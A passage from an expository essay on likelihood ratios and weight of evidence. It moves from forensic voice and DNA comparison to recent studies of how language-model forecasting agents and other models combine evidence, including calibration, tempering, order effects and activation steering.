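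They also proved that using more evidence never increases the expected loss of the best decision. On average, the best decision based on a score is therefore at least as good as the best decision made without it, and the best decision based on all the features is at least as good as the one based on the score. More evidence may not improve the decision in a particular case. But if two recordings come from the same speaker, the chance that the full evidence will reduce the score's likelihood ratio by a factor of 100 or more is at most 1%.

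Boonstra and colleagues illustrated this with 10,000 simulated cases of DNA profiles from siblings or unrelated people. Their score counted how many genetic variants, out of a possible 20, two people shared at ten places in the genome. A score of nine favoured neither explanation. Using the full profiles instead of this count usually moved the ratio towards the truth, but sometimes moved it away. Adding profiles from five more places had a similar effect, and adding the parents' profiles provided much stronger evidence. They argued that every practical ratio reduces the data in this sense, and that today's full profile will look partial when laboratories can measure more.

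More specifically, they objected that Neumann and Ausdemore's earlier simulations had fixed the suspect's true characteristics at chosen values, one of them about three standard deviations from the population average. Such simulations show that large discrepancies can happen, but not how often they would in casework.

I think the 2024 reply is right that a correct ratio for the score is the correct update for someone who knows only the score. The critics' concern about rarity still matters in practice, because a court may believe that the ratio covers everything in the recordings when the examiner knows that it doesn't. In an example from the reply, two measurements are both 5, which gives a ratio of 5.6 in favour of a common source. But if the suspect's true value is 0, the ratio for the full evidence is 0.013, or about 75 to 1 against a common source. The example is contrived, since the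 suspect's own measurement would have to be five standard deviations off. Still, an examiner who knew the true value and reported 5.6 would mislead the court. Boonstra and colleagues ask examiners to check whether what they have seen beyond the score would lower the ratio, and ISO requires them to consider all available task-relevant information.

A better score can also reduce the disagreement. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) compared score-based ratios with true ones in simulations and favoured scores that reflect how typical the items are as well as how similar they are. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) instead models the features themselves, combining neural networks with Bayesian calculation.

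### Calibrated weights that lose evidence

A system that outputs a likelihood ratio of 1 for every pair of recordings is perfectly calibrated. This output has probability 1 whether the speakers are the same or different, so its likelihood ratio is 1. But the system is useless because its score is not sufficient and loses all the evidence in the recordings.

The sum of calibrated weights may also be wrong. Suppose two voice programs analyse the same recordings, each performs as well as the one in the running example, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8 within each class. If both report 3.0 nats, the sum is 6.0 nats, a factor of about 400. If the scores are jointly normal within each class, the correct total is 6.0/1.8 = 3.3 nats, a factor of 28.

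Examiners can correct this by fitting the programs' coefficients jointly, as with overlapping medical tests. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) uses this method to combine different ways of analysing a text, and *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) provides software to do the same with voice programs. The fit works because the two reports still contain the evidence and only the sizes of the values they give need adjusting.

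Separate reports on two clues sometimes leave out the evidence in whether the clues agree. Suppose each clue is present half the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true, but the two agree 90% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false.

| Clues | Probability if true | Probability if false | Joint factor | Sum of stand-alone weights (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 | 0 |
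| Only the first present | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Only the second present | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Both absent | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 | 0 |

Each clue alone has zero weight, as with the two coins that may match. Two examiners who each see one clue should therefore both report zero, and both reports are calibrated. A court that adds the reports always gets zero, although the clues together multiply or divide the odds by 9. The sum has a Cllr of 1, compared with 0.47 for the joint ratio.

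No choice of coefficients can fix this, because both reports are always zero. Testing each examiner's calibration wouldn't reveal the problem, since both would pass. Someone has to look at the two clues together to recover the evidence. Voice comparison depends on the same kind of evidence, because a recording of the caller and a recording of the suspect may each reveal nothing alone about whether the speakers are the same person.

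## A forecasting agent that adds likelihood ratios estimated by a language model

A voice examiner can measure how strongly a score counts as evidence by running the program on thousands of recordings from known speakers. This is harder for a program that forecasts world events, because each web search returns text that has never come up before. One option is to ask a language model how well each result fits "yes" and "no", turn the answers into weights, and add them up. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared this with having the model state a new probability after each search, and found that stating the probability directly gave better forecasts.

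### Two ways to update a forecast

Murphy's agent is a language model that answers yes-or-no questions about the future, taking up to ten steps to search the web and fetch data. At each step it updates a short record of its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The model writes each new probability directly, so the update need not follow Bayes' rule. On 400 questions from the public benchmark ForecastBench, this agent did better than a baseline made from market prices and historical frequencies, so it is a strong comparison for any explicit method.

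The explicit method replaces the model's own probability with a sum:

final log-odds = initial log-odds + α × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_T)

Here λₜ is the estimated weight of the results of search t, and α is the tempering factor. The initial log-odds come from the market price if the question has one, and otherwise from a probability of 0.50.

### From two ratings to a weight

Murphy took the method of estimating the weights from Amin (2026), in *Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making*. The program tells the model to assume that the answer is "yes" and asks how typical the new text would be of such a world, from 0 to 10. A separate request does the same for "no", so that the model rates each outcome without having to choose between them. The two ratings give

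λ = ln[(rating for yes + 0.5) / (rating for no + 0.5)].

The added 0.5 prevents a rating of zero from producing an infinite weight. The largest possible weight is ln(10.5/0.5), or 3.04 nats.

Suppose a question starts at a probability of 0.40 and three searches receive ratings of 8 and 3, 6 and 7, and 9 and 4. Their weights are 0.89, −0.14 and 0.75 nats, which sum to 1.49. Adding the full sum to the log-odds would raise the probability to 0.75. Multiplying the sum by an α of 0.35 first raises the probability to 0.53, and an α of 0.05 raises it only to 0.42.

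The agent doesn't need to add a weight for its choice of search query. That choice depends only on what the agent has already read, so it cancels from the likelihood ratio, as Turing's decision to stop did. But the text a search returns depends on the query, so most versions of the method showed the query to the model.

Some versions also showed the model the agent's record, with the probability removed, or the results of all earlier searches. These versions asked it to judge only what the new text added, which means estimating a conditional weight. Three versions replaced the search results, which averaged 7,571 characters, with summaries averaging 798.

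### Scores on the same evidence

Murphy tested the methods on 80 ForecastBench questions. Some covered several dates, so there were 154 outcomes to predict. Every method received the same recorded sequence of search results, so differences in the scores can't be due to better searching.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Murphy reports a rescaled version, the Brier Index:

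Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 0.50 scores 50. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so lower is better.

| Method, and what the model saw when rating | Best α | Brier Index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability alone | – | 63.08 | 0.117 |
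| Full text | 0.05 | 63.11 | 0.114 |
| Full text and query | 0.05 | 63.13 | 0.112 |
| Full text, query and earlier results | 0 | 63.08 | 0.117 |
| Full text, query and record | 0.35 | 64.93 | 0.097 |
| Full text, query, record and earlier results | 0.20 | 64.29 | 0.093 |
| Summary, query and record | 0.35 | 65.13 | 0.107 |
| Summary, query and earlier summaries | 0.20 | 65.18 | 0.126 |
| Summary, query, record and earlier summaries | 0.35 | 65.73 | 0.103 |
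| Free restatement | – | 70.38 | 0.083 |

Rating the raw text without context barely improved on the initial probability. The best explicit version gained 2.65 points, while free restatement gained 7.30 from the same searches. The Brier score was 0.136 for the initial probability, 0.117 for the best explicit version and 0.088 for free restatement.

Murphy chose each α on the same 80 questions used for scoring. An α of zero returns the initial probability, so no explicit version could score below 63.08, and the gains above that figure are probably slightly overstated. The restated forecasts had no α to tune, but they still scored higher than the explicit versions.

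The sample is too small to show whether the agent's record helped the best explicit version. Removing the record, with α held at 0.35, raised the Brier score by 0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.012 to 0.029. The gap between the best explicit version and free restatement is 0.030, about five times as large, and an interval of similar width around it would exclude zero.

The ratings came from Gemini 3 Flash, whereas most of Murphy's agents ran on the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the restated forecasts came from Pro, part of the gap is due to the difference between models.

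### What a tempering factor near zero means

Multiplying a weight by α is the same as raising its likelihood ratio to the power α. An α of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and with an α of 0 the evidence has no effect. At an α of 0.35, the largest possible weight from one search falls from 3.04 to 1.07 nats, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.74. At 0.05, it falls to 0.15 nats, enough to move the probability from 0.50 to only 0.54.

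Double counting is the usual reason for tempering, but it can't fully explain a best value of 0.05. If nine searches all returned the same evidence and the weights were otherwise correct, the sum would be nine times too large, and the right α would be 1/9, or about 0.11. The smaller value suggests that the ratings carried little information about the outcome.

Suppose that every search receives a weight of 1.5 nats in one direction or the other, and that the searches are independent. If the direction is right 52% of the time, the correct weight is ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08 nats, so the right α is 0.08/1.5, or about 0.05. If it is right 63% of the time, the correct weight is 0.53 nats and the right α is about 0.35. The ratings were therefore nearly worthless when the model saw only the raw text, and modestly useful when it also saw the agent's record.

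Even at 0.35, the same factor applies to every search, so it shrinks the weight of an official announcement as much as that of a rumour that five websites copied from one another. It also can't correct a weight with the wrong sign.

### Why the sum fell short

One likely cause is that typicality ratings aren't likelihoods. A text rated 8 isn't necessarily twice as probable as one rated 4. The formula also gives very different weights to equal differences in rating. Ratings of 1 and 0 produce a weight of 1.10 nats, while ratings of 10 and 9 produce 0.10, so a one-point difference counts eleven times as much when the text seems odd under both outcomes. Murphy also tried asking the model for the log-likelihood ratio directly, in a single request. The answers were too large, often had the wrong sign, and gave worse forecasts throughout. That result rules out one alternative to the ratings. Murphy's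 α is only a rescaling, so it doesn't test whether a better conversion from ratings to weights would help.

Successive searches also overlap, and the ablations (versions with one ingredient added or removed) provide some evidence about this. Showing the model the agent's record raised the score for full text from 63.13 to 64.93. But the record may have helped by explaining what the text was about, as well as by showing what the agent already knew.

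Replacing the record with the full earlier results gave no improvement over the initial probability, although by the chain rule the full results should work at least as well. Eight earlier results would come to about 60,000 characters, and I suspect the model failed to separate new information from old. With short summaries instead, the same design scored 65.18.

In Murphy's test, replacing the full text with summaries raised the score in all three comparable designs, by 0.20, 2.10 and 1.44 points. Summaries may not be sufficient, since they can drop details that matter, but here the model gained more from the shorter text than it lost from missing details. The agent's record is also a summary, and adding the earlier summaries to it raised the score from 65.13 to 65.73, a difference too small to interpret with 80 questions.

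None of the ablations varied the cap of 3.04 nats. The best values of α are all well below 1, so the weights were too large on average. Raising the cap for every search would therefore hardly help, though a higher cap could still matter for the occasional decisive result.

Adding up likelihood ratios also leaves no way to reconsider old evidence. In one run on a question from a different benchmark, about whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025, the agent was at 0.05 when it learned of the executive order renaming the Gulf. It jumped to 0.65, a change of 3.56 nats, more than the cap allows. Seven steps later it was still at 0.65. Then, while writing its final answer, it combined two things it had already noticed and concluded that the site used fixed map images that someone would have to redraw. It dropped to 0.28, and the answer turned out to be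 "no". The explicit method couldn't have included that last change of −1.56 nats, because it came without a new search. The other four runs didn't make the connection, and the average of all five was 0.57, so free restatement doesn't reliably find such connections.

### The case for explicit updating

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the software directing language models should be Bayesian, though the models themselves need not be. Their example is a program that writes code with the help of several models and tools. A controller keeps a probability that the code will pass its tests, updates it after each message, and requests another message only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Their update rule has the same form as Murphy's, except that each source has its own α.

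The main difference is that Papamarkou and colleagues want the controller to learn the weights from past tasks with known results. It would fit a model of how often code passes after a given kind of message, then divide that probability by the initial one. In log-odds, this is the subtraction the physicists used to remove their training mix. Papamarkou and colleagues also warn that repeated calls to one model produce overlapping evidence, and they recommend tempering, pooling related messages, or asking a human when the result looks fragile. Their examples are design sketches without experiments. Murphy tested adding the weights without learning them from past tasks, so the negative result is stronger evidence against untrained ratings than against Papamarkou and colleagues' full proposal.

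I doubt one detail of the proposal, which is to set each source's α from its past log loss so that sources with worse predictions count for less. A source can have a high log loss because it is weak rather than wrong. If a weak source already reports small, correct weights, they need no further shrinking.

Amin wants likelihoods for a different reason. A model's probability combines the evidence with the model's own prior, which may not suit the case. For example, a model with a prior of 0.50 that a job applicant is qualified might give one applicant a probability of 0.60, which means the evidence multiplied the odds by 1.5. If only one applicant in ten is qualified, the same evidence raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/6, a probability of 0.14. Amin is therefore mistaken in saying that likelihood ratios are insufficient for computing new probabilities even when the model's prior is known. The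 correction is difficult because nobody knows what prior the model used.

Amin tested the approach on 1,000 résumés with five language models, taking the median of their ratings. It cut the total cost of hiring mistakes, interviews and phone screens by 34% compared with the best single model. Amin attributes 51% of the saving to combining the models and 43% to sequential updating, which gives some support to the explicit method. But the updating assumes that a résumé and a phone interview are independent given the applicant's quality, which could easily be false if a well-coached applicant does better at both. Murphy's design isolates the effect of the update better, because both of its methods use the same evidence.

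*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) challenges Murphy's result more directly. Its program shows a language model one piece of evidence at a time. The model labels in words how strongly the piece supports each possible answer, and the program converts these labels into likelihoods. The model also names the source behind each piece, and the program keeps only one piece per source. On the same fixed evidence, the program did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration than a model that read everything at once and gave a single forecast. It still did better in comparisons that controlled for access to the prior and for the amount of computing.

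The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues compared their sum with a single reading of all the evidence, whereas Murphy compared a sum with a method that rewrote its record after every search. Chen and colleagues also tempered their weights, but removed repeated sources first. Like the cap in the autism score, removing repeats discards any extra information they contain, though this loss may be small when many web pages quote the same report.

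### Likelihoods learned from labelled examples

In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) did learn their likelihoods from known outcomes, though for a different task. While a language model writes a long solution to a maths problem, their tracker estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. "Prefix-safe" means the tracker uses only what the model has produced so far. Its evidence can be a numerical score such as the model's uncertainty about the next word, signs in the text such as self-correction, or patterns in the model's internal activity.

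Song and colleagues estimated a likelihood ratio for each observation by counting how often it occurred in solutions that ended correctly and in solutions that didn't. For each observation, the tracker adds the logarithm of this ratio to the current log-odds. They tested the tracker on separate questions.

Between observations, the tracker adjusts its belief for the chance that a sound solution has gone wrong or a bad one has recovered. If each has a 10% chance of happening, a belief of 0.90 becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.52. Shrinking the total in this way limits how far a run of overlapping observations can push it. Tempering instead shrinks each new weight and leaves the old total unchanged. The tracker needs some limit of this kind because a solution typically supplied between 17 and 44 observations, each based on text that included the text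 used for the previous one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not describe this dependence correctly.

With numerical scores alone, the tracker had a better Brier score than a moving average of the same scores in all nine of the main settings, but it ranked right and wrong solutions worse than the best simple baseline in eight of them. Signs in the text and patterns in the internal activity often improved the ranking. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, text signs raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.110, and 0.069 of the gain remained when the comparison included a classifier trained on the same partial solutions. On problems from the AIME competition, and with the model Qwen3-14B on the hardest MATH-500 problems, every kind of evidence ranked solutions worse than the best baseline did. In several settings, the tracker's Brier score was also no better than that of a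 simpler method that calibrated only the latest score.

Resolved forecasting questions could provide labels for the search agent in the same way. A program could use some questions to estimate a weight for each combination of ratings, then test those weights on other questions. Murphy's α is a fit of this kind with one parameter, and 80 questions are too few to estimate many more.

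## How far language models' updates match the evidence

When a language model restates its probability after every search, each pair of consecutive probabilities implies a weight of evidence. Murphy found that restated forecasts were more accurate than sums of ratings, but this doesn't show that each revision was the right size. A forecaster can overreact to one result, overreact the other way to the next, and still end near the right probability. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) examined the revisions themselves in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using biological experiments with known results. All but one of their models clearly revised too far, and the model with the best forecasts revised more than twice as far as the outcomes justified.

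### Reading a weight from two probabilities

Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 hypotheses, half of them true, on three subjects: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes particular cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. One hypothesis is that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. The researchers hold back the measurement that settles the question and reveal up to 16 others, such as the drug's effect on SGMS2 in other cell lines, mixed with irrelevant ones.

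The model gives a probability before it has any findings, then again with one finding, with two, and so on. If pₖ is its probability with k findings, the weight it gave to finding k is

wₖ = logit of pₖ − logit of pₖ₋₁,

which Igoe and colleagues convert to decibans. A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.50 has given the finding 1.76 decibans. Like the difference of two classifiers' logits in particle physics, this is a conditional weight, since both probabilities take the earlier findings into account. A constant error in the model's log-odds cancels, so a model can start from an absurd probability and still update correctly.

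Each probability comes from a fresh request that includes all the findings so far but not the model's earlier answers. An "update" here is the difference between two separate judgements.

### Testing the size of an update

Nobody knows the correct weight of each finding, so a test of the model's updates has to use outcomes. Suppose a model starts near 0.40, and 40% of the hypotheses prove true when a finding barely changes that probability. An update of +6 decibans multiplies the odds by about 4, so 73% of the hypotheses that get this update should be true. If only 50% are, the odds have risen by a factor of 1.5, or 1.76 decibans, and the model should have updated by only 0.29 times as much as it did.

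Igoe and colleagues made this comparison for thousands of updates, which they sorted into five groups by size and five by starting probability. Within each range of starting probabilities, they compared the odds of truth in each size group with the odds in the group closest to zero. They plotted the justified change against the actual one, in decibans, and fitted a line through the origin. A slope of 1 means updates are the right size on average, and a lower slope means overreaction. The slope is also a tempering factor, because multiplying every update by the slope would correct the updates on average.

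Without further training or written reasoning, Qwen3-30B-A3B had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. People drawing chips from bags, by contrast, updated too little. Igoe and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3 on the true outcomes and called them Ibis0. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy to state a probability directly, with a reward that fell as the squared error grew. Its slope was 0.89, and it was the only model whose 95% interval included 1. Another copy, trained with log loss, was a classifier that outputs a single number instead of text. It had the most accurate forecasts, but its slope was only 0.41.

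| Model | Brier score | Slope | Extra weight for a finding placed first (decibans) | Departure from a sum (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.13 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | – | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | – | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | – | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.89 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | – | −0.27 | 0.98 |
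| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.41 | +1.01 | 4.16 |

The slopes missing from the table lie between 0.13 and 0.89. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 did no better than a forecaster who always says 0.50, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. They still ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four. Their main fault was that their probabilities were too low overall.

The classifier forecasts best despite its badly sized updates, partly because a Brier score also rewards a good starting point. On genetic variants, it gave the true answer an average probability of 0.73 before it had any findings, and all 16 findings added only 0.05. Variants that people tend to inherit together carry similar information, so the classifier could get some of the answers from its training data. On the genes that cancer cells need, it started near 0.50 and gained 0.18, so it did learn from the evidence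 there. But errors in successive updates can cancel. If two findings should add +1 and 0 decibans and a model adds +5 and −4, its total is right even though both updates are wrong.

The 0.89 slope also needs a caveat, because the slope leaves out every update of exactly zero, and 68% of that model's updates were zero, compared with 1% of the classifier's. Models that write their probabilities as text often repeat the same round number. The test therefore ignores the findings that left the number unchanged, some of which may have warranted an update of a deciban or two. Random variation between answers, by contrast, makes text-writing models look more prone to overreaction than they are, so part of Qwen3's 0.13 may be noise. The classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so this kind of noise can't explain its 0.41.

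An average slope also doesn't show whether a model gives the most weight to the most relevant findings. Biologists ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance. For example, they ranked evidence from the same drug in another cell line above evidence from a different drug in the same cell line. Across the three subjects, the rank correlation between this order and the size of the updates was 0.18 to 0.37 for the model with a slope of 0.89, and 0.09 to 0.19 for the classifier. Where all the models departed from the biologists' order in the same way, as they did on genetic variants, the order itself may be wrong.

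### Order and addition

By the chain rule, a fixed set of findings must have the same total weight in any order. Igoe and colleagues put one strong supporting finding first, fourth, seventh or tenth among nine neutral ones. The classifier's final log-odds were about one deciban higher when the strong finding came first. This difference is small, about the smallest weight that Good thought people could perceive, but it is an error however strong each finding really is. Adding written reasoning reduced the advantage of coming first by about half a deciban, both before and after training. In the trained model this slightly overcorrected, giving later findings a small advantage.

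A second test checked whether weights add. The researchers paired a supporting finding with its mirror image, an effect of the same size in the opposite direction. They measured the weight a model gave to each finding alone and to the pair, averaged over both orders. Qwen3's weight for the pair differed from the sum of its separate weights by 7.54 decibans, a factor of 5.7 in the odds. Reinforcement learning reduced the difference to less than one deciban, while the classifier's was still 4.16 decibans.

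The mirror image reports the same experiment with the opposite result, and someone who reads both might reasonably trust each of them less. The findings would then not be conditionally independent, and Bayes' rule would not strictly require their updates to add. A departure of a deciban or so from the sum may therefore be harmless. A factor of 5.7 is much harder to justify, particularly as training removed most of it without making the forecasts worse.

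Updates of the wrong size may still be good enough for choosing which experiment to look at next. Igoe and colleagues used the classifier to predict which hidden experiment would most reduce its own uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way reduced the uncertainty by 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 bits when they asked a language model to pick one and 0.023 for a random choice. However, they measured the reduction with the same classifier. A classifier whose updates are too large will show large reductions in uncertainty, especially for experiments selected because it predicted large reductions. The method only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5 on a different measure, how quickly the probability of the true answer rose.

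### When new evidence shrinks the old log-odds

In EDB-Bio, all the evidence is in the prompt. A model that asks a calculator or a colleague often has an answer of its own already. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much of that earlier opinion survives. Their example is the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, with a calculator that reports 137. They describe the model's response with the equation

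new log-odds = c × old log-odds + φ.

The log-odds compare one answer with another, here 137 with 127. The term φ is the effect of the message, and c, which Kawada and Kellis write as 1 + a, is the weight of the old log-odds. Bayes' rule requires c = 1, so that the old log-odds count in full.

To estimate c, they recorded the probability a model gave to several wrong answers to the same problem, with no message in the prompt. They then presented each wrong answer as a user's statement or a tool's report and recorded its log-odds against the correct answer. The slope of the new log-odds on the old ones is c. In nine models, c was between 0.20 and 0.65. It was lower for tool reports (0.00 to 0.44) than for user statements (0.30 to 0.85) in every model. Gemma-4-E4B had a c of 0.00 for tool reports, so its earlier preference among the answers had no influence on the new log-odds.

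Suppose a model's odds are 99 to 1 for the answer 127 over the answer 137, and a report of either answer provides 3 nats of evidence for that answer. The table shows the results for c = 0.4, ignoring all other answers.

| Messages | Bayes' rule: log-odds of 137 (probability) | c = 0.4: log-odds of 137 (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.60 (0.01) | −4.60 (0.01) |
| 137 | −1.60 (0.17) | +1.16 (0.76) |
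| 137, then 137 from a separate source | +1.40 (0.80) | +3.46 (0.97) |
| 137, then 127 | −4.60 (0.01) | −2.54 (0.07) |
| 127, then 137 | −4.60 (0.01) | +1.06 (0.74) |

One report is enough to overturn a correct, nearly certain answer. Two opposite reports should cancel, but the model ends up favoring the later one because it shrinks the weight of everything before it. A second report that agrees with the first also adds less than it should. The first report of 137 shifts the log-odds by 5.76 nats and the second by only 2.30.

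When Kawada and Kellis gave models two agreeing messages, the combined effect fell short of the sum of their separate effects by 39% to 71% of the first message's shift, where the equation predicted 47% to 91%. Later messages also had more weight, so the total depended on the order of the messages. The shortfall alone could be sensible, because two sources that agree may have copied from each other, but a model correcting for that overlap would reach the same total in either order.

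An exact repeat of a message had much less effect than a second, different message with the same answer. This is roughly what Bayes' rule requires, but the equation doesn't predict it. The equation has no term for overlap between messages, so it predicts that a repeat will count as much as any other report.

The benchmark of c = 1 depends on an assumption about how sources go wrong. If a source is right with probability r, and reports 137 with probability e when it is wrong, then a Bayesian's φ for 137 against 127 is ln[r/(1 − r)] − ln e. A report of 137 is therefore weaker evidence when 137 is a common mistake. If the source tends to make mistakes to which the model already gives high probability, φ falls as the old log-odds rise, and a perfect Bayesian would show a slope below 1. This might justify part of the result for users, whose arithmetic mistakes may resemble the model's. It is a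 poor explanation for the tool reports, which had the lowest slopes, because a faulty calculator has no obvious reason to make humanlike mistakes.

Since c is usually above zero, a model is most likely to accept a wrong report when the report repeats an error the model already tends to make. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most frequent wrong answer in 65% of trials and comparable wrong answers in 6%. A tool that tends to make the same errors as the model is therefore more likely to mislead it than a tool with the same error rate that makes different errors.

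Models can also be able to work out the weight of a piece of evidence and still leave it out of their updates. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles in which checking a proposed solution is easy. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when it was asked to check them with written working, but adopted all of them when they were suggested while it was solving the puzzles. Across the twelve models, the adoption rate for invalid solutions ranged from 93% to 100%.

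### Examples and steering as terms in a sum

Worked examples in a prompt can change a model's behaviour without any retraining. So can activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a paper first posted in November 2025, proposed that both contribute terms to the same log-odds:

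log-odds = a × m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the starting log-odds. The constants a, b, γ and α come from fitting the equation to the model's behaviour.

The main experiments asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say a given statement. Each example in the prompt gave the answer that fitted a particular personality, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. The equation gives the log-odds that the next answer will also fit that personality. If the examples were conditionally independent, their total weight would grow in proportion to N. Earlier work had found slower growth, which the exponent 1 − α represents.

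For example, let b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5. The first example adds 1.5 nats and the sixteenth only 0.19. The log-odds reach zero after 16 examples, and beyond that the model is more likely than not to answer in character. Steering that adds 1.5 nats moves this point to 9 examples, and steering that subtracts 1.5 nats moves it to 25. A small change in steering can therefore change the behaviour suddenly when the log-odds are near zero.

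Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to behaviour at some steering strengths and used it to predict behaviour at others. The predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed ones, and the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed points. Because the equation has only four constants per personality, this close fit is good evidence that the two influences add on the log-odds scale.

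The fit is weaker evidence about beliefs, because the equation assumes that the probability of an answer in character equals the model's belief in that character. The same inference from choice to belief failed for the monkeys. The fit also doesn't show that the examples get the right weight. Growth could be slower because the model sensibly discounts examples that repeat one another, or because it underreacts. Since γ and α come from the behaviour itself, the equation can't be used to determine how much weight the examples deserved.

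Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior, because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount however many examples there are. But one extra piece of independent evidence would produce the same shift, so the shift alone doesn't show that the prior changed. The equation describes averages over many prompts and covers only choices between two possibilities. It breaks down when the steering is too strong, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

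### Equal probabilities, different futures

Someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of heads. That chance is 0.50 both for a person who has seen 32 heads in 64 tosses and for one who has seen 4 heads in 8. If both then see 12 heads in 16 more tosses, the first should move to 45/82, or 0.55, and the second to 17/26, or 0.65. The same tosses add 0.20 nats to the first person's log-odds and 0.64 to the second's. The amount of evidence each person already had, which Keynes called weight, determines here how large the next increment should be.

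In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models update equally after seeing the same evidence in two forms. They gave models either a record of 64 coin tosses written out in order or a one-line summary such as "48 heads and 16 tails". For a Bayesian, the two are equivalent, because the counts are a sufficient statistic. They picked cases in which a model's estimates from the record and the summary agreed to within 0.02, then added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. In Qwen3-32B, it moved equally far after both.

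Li and colleagues express the strength of a belief as the number of new tosses it is worth. They vary the share of heads in the old tosses and in the m new ones, and measure the slope of the final estimate against each share. If the slopes are A for the old share and S for the new, the old evidence is worth m × A/S new tosses. A Bayesian with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones has A = 64/82 and S = 16/82, which gives 64.

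Given a record of 64 coin tosses, nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters updated by as much as 20 to 53 tosses would warrant. With a summary of the tosses, the range was 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The size of the update also depended on the wording of the question. Given a summary, Qwen3-32B updated by as much as 128 tosses would warrant when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred, but only 42 when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss.

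Written reasoning fixed most of this. When three of the models first wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, 64 tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also came close to 64. Li and colleagues concluded that the models keep no count of their evidence and estimate it again from the text each time they answer. When an agent replaces a long history with a summary, as Murphy's forecaster did, the summary should therefore state both the current probability and how much evidence lies behind it, and the agent has to use both in its calculations.

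The coin experiments also limit where Bigelow and colleagues' equation applies. Bigelow and colleagues steer the model for as long as it runs, so the effect remains however much evidence arrives. Li and colleagues altered the activations only once, at the end of a record of tosses, to produce the answer that a different record would have given. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, 16 new tosses removed at least three quarters of that change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. A real record kept about 42% of its influence after the same tosses. Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different internal design, kept the altered answer about as well as one produced by a real record.

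### Training on a Bayesian's answers

One way to correct models that don't add evidence properly is to train them on the answers of a program that does. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied two fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2 9B in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. It has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. One copy was trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes, and the other on the users' true choices.

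The copy trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the copy trained on true choices 69%, while the original model was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained copy. Measuring agreement with the assistant favours the copy trained to imitate it, but that copy's errors were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy.

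Models learn more from a Bayesian's guesses than from the true choices, probably because the early rounds leave many preferences uncertain. The same evidence can therefore precede different true choices, while the Bayesian recommendation for it is always the same. The true choices are the noisier signal, so a model needs more examples to learn from them. Models can still learn well-sized updates from true outcomes. The model with a slope of 0.89 in EDB-Bio did so with 32,000 training hypotheses on each subject.

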